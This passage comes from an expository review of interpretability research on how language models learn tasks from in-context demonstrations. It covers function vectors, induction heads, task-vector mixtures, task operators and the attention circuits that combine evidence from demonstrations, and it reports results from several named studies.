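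where ā(t) is the average output of head a on prompts for that task. The same heads serve every task. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. To apply the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network.

The chosen heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. However, the procedure favours heads whose output depends on how inputs and answers are paired. A head that responded only to the kind of answer would produce much the same output on a shuffled prompt, so step 3 would give it a low score.

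Adding the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt had no demonstrations, while adding the average residual stream raised it to 9.5%. For the largest Llama 2 model, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten demonstrations. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but it mentioned Amsterdam when the function vector for naming capitals was added.

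Function vectors had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers. This suggests that later layers have to process the vector, and that the vector does more than add to the answer's score.

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector works simply by promoting a set of likely answers. The vector for capitals did promote capitals, with Moscow, Bangkok and Paris at the top. They then built a substitute vector that matched how strongly the original promoted each of its top 100 words. The substitute reached 58.1% accuracy on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original, but only 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2%. This suggests that the kind of answer largely specifies the capitals task but barely specifies the antonym task. The contrast is rough, because the result for capitals varied widely between runs, and a substitute matched to the whole vocabulary reached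 only 29.0% on capitals.

Todd and colleagues could also combine some tasks by adding and subtracting their vectors. Given a list of countries, one task was to name the capital of the last country. They built a vector for it as follows:

capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

In GPT-J, this vector gave 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations of the combined task. The corresponding sum for antonyms gave 7%, compared with 25% for demonstrations. Only some tasks therefore seem to have the separable parts that the hypothesis of structured task selection requires.

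### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Function-vector heads, the heads that score highest in this procedure, can attend to earlier answers, and so can induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether they are the same heads by comparing the top 2% of heads on each measure in 12 models. The two sets had no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the other five. But the two measures are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores.

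This correlation helps explain why earlier studies credited induction heads with in-context learning. Disabling the top induction heads also disables some function-vector heads, and losing those causes most of the extra drop in accuracy. The choice of measure also mattered. Olsson and colleagues measured how much prediction improves over the course of a text. On that measure, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters.

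In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads become induction heads. They suggest that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as they spread their attention more widely. But disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores greatly reduces accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Removing induction heads during training would directly test whether function-vector heads can form without them.

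Researchers can find suitable heads without measuring their effect on the answer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) estimates what each head would write if it attended to each type of token as it does on average in ordinary text, ranks the heads by how far their actual output differs from this estimate, and uses the differences to build a function vector. This method needs only one forward pass and no shuffled prompts, and the resulting vectors transfer tasks about as accurately as those built from the causal ranking. The ranking also picks up heads that track position or other content, so a high rank does not by itself mean that a head carries the task.

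### Instructions and demonstrations

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" specifies the same relation as a list of countries paired with their capitals. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions and demonstrations of the same task also produce the same function vector. They adapted the procedure of Todd and colleagues to short written instructions, using about 50 tasks. They replaced the shuffled demonstrations with irrelevant text or instructions for other tasks, matched for the probability the model assigned to them.

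Function vectors from instructions raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But they came mostly from different heads than function vectors from demonstrations. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 heads would share less than one on average, so the two mechanisms are related but far from identical.

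Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using instructions to choose the heads and demonstrations to compute their average outputs, or the reverse. The vectors mostly worked better when the heads were chosen with instructions. Instruction vectors were much more effective in models trained further after pretraining, whereas demonstration vectors worked well in base models too. They take this as a sign that inferring tasks from demonstrations is more basic to language models.

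In most models, adding both vectors improved accuracy more than adding either one alone. This suggests they carry different information, but some of the improvement may come from the intervention being larger, since adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases. The choice of heads may also reflect the method, because Davidson and colleagues compared demonstrations to demonstrations with shuffled answers, but compared instructions to unrelated text. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method missed.

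### Hidden states as mixtures of tasks

A model that is still unsure of the relation needs to represent more than one task. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that small transformers do this by mixing task vectors. They define the task vector θₖ as the average residual stream for task k after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. After t tokens, the residual stream at a given layer is then approximately

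hₜ ≈ μₜ + β₁θ₁ + … + β_K θ_K + ν(sₜ)

Here μₜ is the overall average at that position, and ν(sₜ) encodes the current token. The weights β are nonnegative and sum to one. If they equal the posterior probabilities from Bayes' rule, the residual stream contains the model's uncertainty about the task in a form that later layers can use.

In the earlier example, Australia → Canberra raised the posterior of "capital" from 0.20 to 0.96. A residual stream of this form would start as 0.20 of the "capital" vector plus 0.80 of the "largest city" vector, and that demonstration would shift the weights to 0.96 and 0.04.

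Yan and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of sequence: rolls of biased dice, examples of linear functions and Markov chains. In each case, the model had learned three tasks. The formula fitted well in most layers and at most positions, and the weights closely followed the true posterior as the context grew. For the linear functions and Markov chains, it fitted less well in the last layers, where the encoding of the current token depended on the task.

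A close fit could still be a by-product of some other computation, so the researchers also replaced the mixture in the residual stream with a random one and compared the model's output with the prediction implied by the new mixture. For Markov chains, the KL divergence between the two was 0.23 without the replacement and 0.06 with it. When the researchers assigned the vectors to the wrong tasks, the divergence stayed between 0.14 and 0.20. This is stronger evidence for an internal posterior than a match between outputs, because changing the mixture changed the predictions in the expected way.

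The mixture can only interpolate between known tasks, so it cannot describe every new one. Yan and colleagues trained models on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks, which made up the other 10%. Models trained with few rare tasks represented new tasks largely within the space spanned by the common task vectors, while models trained with many used directions nearly at right angles to that space.

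Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, so this geometry alone proves little. The researchers therefore suppressed each set of directions in turn and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost:

| Training data | Common task vectors suppressed: loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks | Other directions suppressed: loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
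|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear functions | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A loss above 100% means the model did worse than it would with no context. Suppressing random directions caused a loss of only about 2–3%. The same network can therefore contain one mechanism for selecting known tasks and another for learning new ones, and either can fail while the other still works.

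Yan and colleagues also looked at why more training tasks push a model towards the general method. When they kept the amount of data per rare task fixed, the shift disappeared over the range they could test, while making the model wider only delayed it. They conclude that the shift comes from too little data on each task rather than a lack of capacity to store the tasks.

### Where the mixture breaks down

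The formula depends on the kind of data. In the dice, regression and Markov sequences, the next token depends only on the task and the current token. Yan and colleagues built a counterexample in which the next token depends on a long history. They hid a balanced string of 20 brackets, like a longer version of (()()), among random digits. The latent task is the string, one of 16,796 possible. At each position, the next bracket of the string replaced the digit with probability 0.25.

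At positions where the model had to match a distant bracket, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the residual stream. The model was keeping track of the whole sequence of brackets so far, which explained all but about 3% of the variation. No fixed vector per task could capture this, because the model's state changed with the history even when the task stayed the same. For Markov chains in which each token depended on up to ten previous tokens, a version of the formula that accounted for those tokens still held.

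A list of countries is closer to the Markov case, because once the relation is "capital", the answer for Kenya does not depend on which countries came before. A task vector is less likely to be enough for a prompt whose rule depends on all the preceding text.

Yan and colleagues also looked for this geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, including translation into French and antonyms, and made unfamiliar versions by applying an unnatural change to the input or the answer. With more demonstrations of a familiar task, the residual stream moved towards that task's vector, but with the unfamiliar versions it stayed nearly at right angles to the space of task vectors. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers, except in Gemma 3 4B.

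In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B was given between 0 and 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight on the right persona rose from one third to 0.95. This looks like a posterior, but nobody can calculate the true posterior for comparison. The experiments also included no interventions on the pretrained models, so the causal evidence comes only from the small transformers.

### How a vector becomes an answer

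A vector for "capital" contains no information about the country in the query, so the model still has to combine the two. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that the model can do this by addition. They passed the residual stream after each layer directly to the output layer to see which word ranked highest. In one example, they prompted GPT-2 medium for the capital of Poland. After several layers with no clear candidate, the top word became "Poland". Then the MLP in layer 19 of 24 added a vector, and the top word changed to "Warsaw".

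The same added vector works for other countries. When Merullo and colleagues added it to a residual stream that favoured "China", the top word became "Beijing". Older word vectors are known for similar arithmetic, in which the difference between Warsaw and Poland is roughly the same as the difference between Beijing and China.

The notation of Bu and colleagues, in which all capitals share the component a, shows why this works. Suppose a and b are at right angles, and a country's vector is 0.1a + b. If a layer adds a, the result is 1.1a + b. Its match with each candidate, measured by the dot product, is:

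- the country's own capital, a + b: 1.1|a|² + |b|²
- a capital with the opposite b, a − b: 1.1|a|² − |b|²
- the country itself, 0.1a + b: 0.11|a|² + |b|²

The model predicts the correct capital because the residual stream still contains the country's own b. The layer only has to add a, which represents the relation and is the same for every country. The residual stream is therefore essential here, though Bu and colleagues note that earlier theories of in-context learning often overlooked it.

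Merullo and colleagues tested the added vector in prompts that repeated a country's name among random words, with nothing to suggest capitals. They replaced the output of each of the last six MLPs with the vector. On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth to third among the model's predictions, but it ranked first only 21.3% of the time. The vector had no real effect for about 37% of the capitals, perhaps because the model only weakly associated them with their countries.

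The mechanism also appeared only in one-to-one relations. Currency is many-to-one, since France and Germany share the euro, so a model may recall currencies in some other way. When the answer was already in the prompt, disabling some of the MLPs hurt performance little, which suggests that the model uses this arithmetic mainly to recall stored facts, and not to copy from the prompt.

Some function vectors cannot be offsets of this kind. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice to "hot" would give "hot" again, so v would have to be zero. Yet Todd and colleagues extracted a vector that made GPT-J produce antonyms. They added their vectors about a third of the way through the network, whereas Merullo and colleagues saw the switch from country to capital about two thirds of the way through. The function vector may determine which relation later layers apply,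 and for capitals those layers may then apply it by adding an offset. This sequence would be consistent with both findings, but neither group tested it directly.

### Mappings that one vector cannot carry

A single inserted vector fails on some tasks that the full prompt can handle. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that it acts like one demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. They derive this for transformers with linear attention, a simplified form without the usual softmax. If the inserted demonstration has input p and output q, the model can apply only a mapping of the form

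W = c · q pᵀ, so that Wx = c(p · x) q

where c is a constant. W is a rank-one matrix, which means that every output is a multiple of q. Such a matrix cannot in general reverse its own mapping. If Wx = y and Wy = x, then x and y are both multiples of q, so y = kx for some number k. Applying W to both sides gives x = ky = k²x, so k is 1 or −1. The matrix can therefore send two items to each other only if they are identical or exact opposites.

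Dong and colleagues tested this prediction with prompts that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The equivalent for countries would be "Japan → Tokyo, Paris → France, Kenya →". They gave Llama 7B ten demonstrations and compared the full prompt with the task vector:

| Task | Full prompt, both directions | Task vector, one direction | Task vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
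| Upper and lower case | 1.00 | 0.91 and 0.99 | 0.55 |
| English and Spanish | 0.64 | 0.88 and 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Singular and plural | 0.76 | 0.78 and 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Antonyms | 0.83 | – | 0.73 |

With the letters, inserting the vector made the model output the right letter, but often in the wrong case. Antonyms were an exception, which fits the theory if the model represents them roughly as opposites.

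Taken literally, though, the theory rules out tasks that task vectors handle well, such as naming capitals. If every output were a multiple of one vector, the model could not give Nairobi for Kenya and Ankara for Turkey. Real models also have MLPs, which store facts and must do much of the computation after the vector is inserted. The failure on two-way tasks is therefore good evidence that task vectors are limited, but weaker evidence that rank-one matrices cause the limit.

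Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, replace the fixed vector with an operation that depends on the query. They start from an exact description of what demonstrations do to an attention head. Let u be the head's output with the demonstrations present, and u′ its output when it can attend only to the other tokens. Then

u = w · u′ + b

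where w is the share of attention that remains on the other tokens and b is what the head reads from the demonstrations. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the demonstrations, w is 0.3. The demonstrations therefore shrink what the head would otherwise have written and add something new.

A task operator stores the average w and b for each head at many positions in the prompt, and applies them to a new query without demonstrations. Because w multiplies the head's current output, the result depends on the query. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B with eight demonstrations:

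| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Upper case | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversal | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |

The gap is largest on reversal, where the right output depends on the details of the input. Much of the advantage comes from storing information at more positions. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy on reversal dropped from 39.1% to 7.8% when Xiong and colleagues limited the operator to the fixed template words, but accuracy on translation stayed at 67.2%. For a simple word-to-word task like translation, the template positions seem to carry nearly everything the model needs.

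Xiong and colleagues also tried the scaling and the shift separately at the template positions. In Qwen3-4B, either part alone gave 0% on translation and upper case. They conclude that the two parts work only together. A different added vector, the function vector, did work in the same model, reaching 94.5% on upper case. The eight tasks include no two-way mappings, so it remains unknown whether task operators overcome the limit that Dong and colleagues found.

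## How evidence from several demonstrations is combined

A function vector forms at the last token of the prompt, but the evidence for it comes from earlier pairs such as "Japan → Tokyo". In the Bayesian formula, each demonstration has a likelihood that does not depend on the other demonstrations. A model could therefore process each pair separately and combine the results at the end. Earlier pairs could also affect how the model processes later ones. Pretrained models do some of both, in proportions that depend on the task.

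### Cutting the links between demonstrations

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) identifies which positions in a prompt must exchange information. The paper studies Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, on five tasks it does well: naming a country's capital, naming an athlete's sport, putting a verb into the past tense, capitalising a word and copying a word.

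Information passes between positions only through attention, so a researcher can cut the link from position A to position B by changing what B's attention heads read at A. At each position, a head reads a key, which determines how much attention the position gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Bakalova and colleagues replaced A's keys and values in every layer and head with those from a prompt of random words in the same layout. They did this only for B, so all other positions could still read the original ones.

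They started with a minimal set of links, the parallel circuit. For the Kenya prompt, it would contain only these:

- from each demonstrated country to its own capital
- from each demonstrated capital to the last arrow
- from Kenya to the last arrow

With only these links, the model has to read each pair alone and combine the results at the last arrow. (The actual prompts used a tab in place of the arrow.) Bakalova and colleagues then added links between demonstrations where the task needed them. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations:

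| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Links between demonstrations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalising a word | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Copying a word | 1.00 | 0.96 | Not needed |

The parallel circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitals and capitalisation. With the added links, the circuits reached at least 90% on all five tasks.

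For capitals, adding only the links between countries raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.81, while adding only the links between capitals raised it to 0.61. Links from each capital to the later countries worked as well as those between countries, at 0.82, so the chosen circuit is sufficient but not the only one possible. Even with a single demonstration, accuracy doubled from 0.23 to 0.46 when the query had access to the demonstrated country.

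Larger models depended less on these links for capital cities. In the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, the parallel circuit scored 0.78 and 0.80 on this task, compared with 0.90 and 0.89 for the full models. It still did badly on capitalisation, scoring 0.16 and 0.34. The smaller model's sharp drop on capital cities may therefore be partly due to its size.

The separators inside the demonstrations hardly mattered. Cutting all their links lowered accuracy on capitals only from 0.88 to 0.85. Deleting template words from a prompt lowers accuracy much more, but it also destroys the layout, which cutting links preserves.

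### What each link carries

Bakalova and colleagues tested what information a link carries by replacing that information with information from prompts that differed in one respect. Accuracy did not fall when they used prompts with other correct pairs for the links from the demonstrated answers to the last arrow. The last arrow therefore receives information about the task, and the particular cities do not affect the answer.

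Gemma-2 2B failed at four of the five tasks when given mismatched pairs such as "France → London" instead of correct ones. London is still a capital, so a model that used only the kind of answer would have been unaffected. Gemma-2 2B evidently uses the pairing as well, although many of its wrong answers were still cities. In the fifth task, naming an athlete's sport, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy with mismatched pairs. This may explain why random labels do little harm in some of the datasets that Min and colleagues tested.

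The links between demonstrations carry less specific information. Replacing the earlier countries with other countries made almost no difference. With ten demonstrations, replacing them with random words lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.73 when the words affected only how the model read the query, and to 0.65 when they affected only how it read the later demonstrations. This suggests that these links convey that the list consists of countries. That could help a model read "Turkey" as a country rather than a bird, though the experiment did not test individual names. The links between capital cities mainly convey the kind of answer. In the capitalisation task, the links between answers sometimes also carry information about the task.

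Information passes between demonstrations mostly in the lower half of the network, and the results are collected at the last token in the middle and upper layers. The heads that contribute most to the function vector mainly move these results to the last token.

Bakalova and colleagues also tested whether the last token draws more on demonstrations that resemble the query. They replaced the attention keys or queries on the gathering links with those from other correct prompts, and accuracy barely changed on any task. So a query about Kenya does not seem to draw more on a demonstration about Uganda than on one about France, whereas an induction-like lookup would depend on such a resemblance.

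Links between demonstrations also help in models other than Gemma. Bakalova and colleagues trained small transformers on linear regression with some links missing from the start. Shallow models with only the parallel links had much higher error than models with all the links. Adding links among the inputs and among the outputs eliminated the difference.

### When most demonstrations fit two tasks

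Reading each pair alone is riskier when many of the pairs are ambiguous. Verbs such as "put" and "spread" have the same form in the present and past, so "put → put" fits both the past-tense task and copying. Bakalova and colleagues varied how many of the ten demonstrations used such verbs:

| Ambiguous demonstrations | Full model | Parallel circuit | Links between neighbouring demonstrations added |
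|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

When the parallel circuit made an error, it usually copied the query. With seven ambiguous verbs, a larger set of links, including some through the separators, brought accuracy to 0.90.

Reading demonstrations in parallel can fail, possibly because an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. In the invented example of "capital" and "largest city", suppose each demonstration, read alone, contributed its own posterior for "capital", which is 0.20 for an ambiguous pair and 0.96 for an identifying one. The average over seven ambiguous pairs and three identifying ones would be 0.43, which would favor "largest city". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by 95 for each identifying pair, giving odds of more than 200,000 to 1 for "capital". The average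 is wrong because it counts the prior again for every ambiguous pair, although these pairs add no evidence.

Links between demonstrations could fix this in two ways. The ambiguous pairs could take on the right task from the identifying ones, or the identifying pairs could change so that they outweigh the ambiguous ones. To distinguish these, Bakalova and colleagues changed what the last token read from each kind of pair, starting from an accuracy of 0.90:

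| Pairs changed | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A prompt with only ambiguous pairs | 0.90 |
| Ambiguous | A prompt with only identifying pairs | 0.94 |
| Identifying | A prompt with only ambiguous pairs | 0.02 |
| Identifying | A prompt with only identifying pairs | 0.46 |

The ambiguous pairs worked equally well when they came from a prompt without identifying pairs, so they did not need to encode the right task. The 0.46 result is more surprising because the replacements were correct past-tense pairs. The model had processed them without ambiguous verbs nearby, and they could no longer reliably override the tendency to copy. This supports the explanation that the ambiguous pairs change how the model processes the identifying ones.

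### Adding up the contributions

One way for an identifying pair to gain influence is to attract more attention. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this in a follow-up from the same research group. They first measured what each demonstration adds to the function vector of a single prompt. To isolate demonstration i, they let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. The function vector of the whole prompt was then approximately a weighted sum:

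v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depend on each demonstration's position and are the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the real vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sum into prompts without demonstrations, it recovered most of the accuracy that the real vector gave.

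The vector vᵢ can already contain information from earlier demonstrations, so a sum of this kind does not imply that the model processes each demonstration independently. The sum fitted well both with and without links between demonstrations, but the weights differed substantially between the two cases.

On ordinary prompts, including country–capital ones, the heads that build the function vector attend more to recent demonstrations. Links between demonstrations make the heads' attention more even, especially when there are ten demonstrations. But when two thirds of the demonstrations are ambiguous, the heads attend more to the identifying pairs, and the links increase this difference. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave ambiguous pairs the keys of identifying ones. The links improved the function vector most consistently by redirecting attention, while their effect on the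 values varied more.

Bakalova and colleagues found that exchanging keys made no difference, but they tested this on ordinary prompts, where each new key also came from a valid pair for the same task. The two results are compatible if the keys reflect how informative a pair is rather than how closely it resembles the query.

### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

Cutting links shows where information travels but not how the model represents it. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, examined the representations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

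activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the activity of its feature. For any given token, almost every f is zero. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

Kharlapenko and colleagues studied Gemma-1 2B on 23 tasks, including country-to-capital. A task vector averages activations over many prompts, so it differs from the individual activations the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct. When they passed a task vector through the autoencoder, most of the resulting features were unrelated to the task. They therefore adjusted the feature strengths (the f values) to improve the model's answers on prompts without demonstrations, with a penalty that pushed unneeded features to zero. Across several models, this removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving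 the vector's effect.

Many of the remaining features, called task-execution features, are active just before the model has to complete a task. In the phrase "hot and cold", for example, the antonym feature is active on "and". In the prompts, about 90% of these features' total activity fell on the arrows. Adding one of these features to a prompt without demonstrations usually helped with a single task, or with a few closely related ones such as translation from different languages.

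Task-detection features are active on the token that completes a task, and about 97% of their activity fell on the demonstrated answers. Some seem to respond to the relation within a pair. The antonym detector was active on text that contrasted an upper zone with a lower one. But the country detector was active on country names in ordinary news text, so a country name alone may be enough to activate it.

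To test whether detection features activate execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features while keeping the attention patterns fixed. The matching execution features became much less active. Because the attention heads still attended to the same positions, the drop must have come from a change in the information they carried. The connection was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

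Circuits with 500 nodes, each pairing a feature with a type of token, preserved only about 60% of the model's performance on average. The analysis also grouped all the demonstrated answers together, so it cannot show whether detecting the task at the third answer depends on the first two.

### Label tokens as a memory

When a prompt labels sentences "foo" or "bar", the model can look up the right label among the demonstrations. Gao and Gao traced this lookup in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They describe the residual stream at each label token as a slot in a key–value memory. The value is the label itself, and the key is the class of the sentence before it, such as "complaint". In Qwen, the lookup goes like this:

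1. About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the position of its label.
2. Other heads work out the class of the query sentence at the last arrow. Two of them account for about 40% of the effect of changing that class.
3. About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the stored keys and copy the labels that match.
4. The last layers turn the copied labels into an answer.

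Gao and Gao used two interventions to separate the effects of the keys and the values. In the first, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reverses the right answer, and copied either the keys or the values from the swapped prompt into the original for eight of the readers. Copying the values moved the margin 2.16 nats towards the other label, while copying the keys moved it 0.56 nats the opposite way. In the second, they kept the labels and replaced one sentence with one from the other class. Copying the keys then moved the margin 0.55 nats in the expected direction, and copying the values moved it 0.10 nats the opposite way. Using a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect, so only the sentence's class matters.

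If a prompt has N slots, of which n match the query, the share of a reader's attention on the matching slots should be

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

where L measures how strongly the head prefers a matching slot and c covers attention to the rest of the prompt. After fitting L and c to prompts with twelve demonstrations, Gao and Gao could predict the attention on prompts with one slot per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen.

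The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where it overestimated the attention for more than 90% of the heads. One reader head put 18% of its attention on the matching slots when there were six and 19% when there were nine. For such a head, adding matching demonstrations mostly splits the same attention among more slots, whereas in the Bayesian formula each further independent demonstration adds its full weight of evidence.

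### The gate and the meaning of the labels

In these prompts, the readers use the slots mainly when a label has appeared more than once. Heads in the early layers detect the repetition, and later heads collect this information at the last arrow as a single direction in the residual stream, which Gao and Gao call the gate. When a reader doesn't use the slots, its attention usually goes to the first token of the prompt instead. When all four labels in a prompt were different, one Qwen reader placed 91% of its attention on the first token. Adding the gate direction lowered this to 37%.

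The gate is much weaker in Llama, which answered with a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen. Small transformers trained from scratch developed a gate only when their training data made lookup useless on prompts without repeats. Models can complete lists of capitals without repeated answers, so this gate cannot be a general requirement for using demonstrations.

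With meaningful labels, the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations (R) was about 2.7–2.9 nats in the three models, and the part that follows word meaning (P) was about 2.2–2.7 nats. P comes mostly from outside the lookup circuit. Disabling all but a few late MLPs reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels but only 1.1 nats with arbitrary ones.

R and P resemble the evidence and prior terms in the Bayesian log odds. But they add up to the margin by definition, so the support for treating them as separate comes from their different routes through the network.

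The lookup also depends on the model representing the relevant class. Rules based on the third letter of a word, for example, never worked, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. For another such rule, accuracy rose from 50% to 71% when Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the slots and the query by hand.

Their account covers two-class labelling and similar choices, with short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations. It does not cover open relation completion, as in the Kenya prompt.

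### The same heads with more demonstrations

Additional demonstrations could bring new heads into use or strengthen the signal in those already in use. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used patterns of arbitrary words to compare these possibilities. In the ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp river lamp", and in ABB it repeats the second. Yang, Campbell and colleagues had earlier found a three-stage circuit for this task. Abstraction heads represent the words by their roles in the pattern, induction heads carry the rule to the query, and retrieval heads fetch the right word.

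In Gemma-2 2B, accuracy on ABA rose from 17% with one demonstration to 99% with ten. Mostly the same attention heads mattered as demonstrations were added, but their effect on the answer grew up to eightfold. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1-8B, but in Qwen3-4B the ranking of the leading heads changed more.

Wessel then copied the activations of these heads from prompts with ten demonstrations into prompts with one or none. The table gives Gemma's accuracy on ABA:

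| Heads copied | No demonstrations | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 17% |
| Retrieval heads only | 18% | 67% |
| All available stages | 56% | 88% |
| Random other heads | Below 1% | 9% |

Without demonstrations, the abstraction stage has no examples to process, so Wessel copied activations from only 16 of the model's 208 heads. The model then gave more ABA or more ABB answers to the same two-word query, depending on which prompt the activations came from.

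Wessel concludes that demonstrations amplify a circuit that already exists in the weights. The heads must exist beforehand, because the weights do not change. The experiment also shows that the model uses mostly the same heads with one demonstration as with ten, and that the later stages can produce the right answer once they receive a strong enough signal.

A function vector can also supply this signal. When Wessel multiplied the vector by 25, it raised accuracy without demonstrations from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when the retrieval heads were disabled. At the vector's natural strength, accuracy was just 2%. The result therefore shows how the later heads respond to a very strong input, which may differ from how they normally work.

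The signal also grows with the number of demonstrations, in a way that resembles accumulating evidence. The effect of the strongest induction-stage head on the difference between the two answers' scores was 1.4 with one demonstration, 2.7 with two, 5.8 with four and 9.0 with ten. Up to four demonstrations, the effect roughly doubled when the number of demonstrations doubled, as Bayesian log odds would, and then it grew more slowly. The comparison with Bayesian log odds is loose, because these figures include only prompts that the model answered correctly, and one head's effect on the scores is not a posterior.

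### Which differences come from the task

In all of these accounts, the model first collects information about each demonstration at its answer or label, and attention heads at the last token then gather it. The evidence comes from models in several families, but all the tasks were short and simple.

The two studies disagree about whether the gathering depends on the query. Gao and Gao found that the readers match the query's class, while Bakalova and colleagues found no preference for similar demonstrations. The difference between their tasks probably explains this. In two-class labelling, only some of the demonstrations carry the label that the query needs, so the model has to pick them out. In a list of capitals, every demonstration shows the same relation and none contains the answer for a query about Kenya, so matching the query would help little.

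The last token also receives different information depending on the task. In labelling, it receives the label itself. In the capital task, it receives the relation, which the model then has to combine with its stored information about Kenya. Wessel's task lies in between, because the model has to infer a rule but can copy the answer from the query.

Tasks also differ in how much the demonstrations influence one another. In Gemma-2 2B, reading each pair alone is nearly enough for copying but not for capitals. Labelling also involves some comparison between demonstrations, since the gate depends on repeated labels.

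Because the studies used different models as well as different tasks, the task may not fully explain their different results. Repeating the key-exchange test on two-class labelling in Gemma-2 2B would separate the effect of the task from that of the model. If the task is responsible, accuracy should fall when the new keys come from demonstrations of the other class.

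## Demonstrations that are ambiguous or mix two tasks

A prompt can fail to identify a single task because it is ambiguous or because it mixes two tasks. The demonstrations in "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Turkey →" are ambiguous because they fit both "capital" and "largest city". In "France → Paris, Japan → yen, Kenya →", the first demonstration follows "capital" and the second follows "currency", so no single relation fits both.

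Ambiguous demonstrations fit both relations equally well, so under Bayes' rule they leave the prior odds unchanged. When a prompt mixes two tasks, each demonstration is strong evidence for one relation, but some demonstrations favor one and some the other. If the predictor assumes that a single relation produced the whole prompt, the odds depend on how many more demonstrations favor one relation than the other.

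### Which rule a model prefers when two fit

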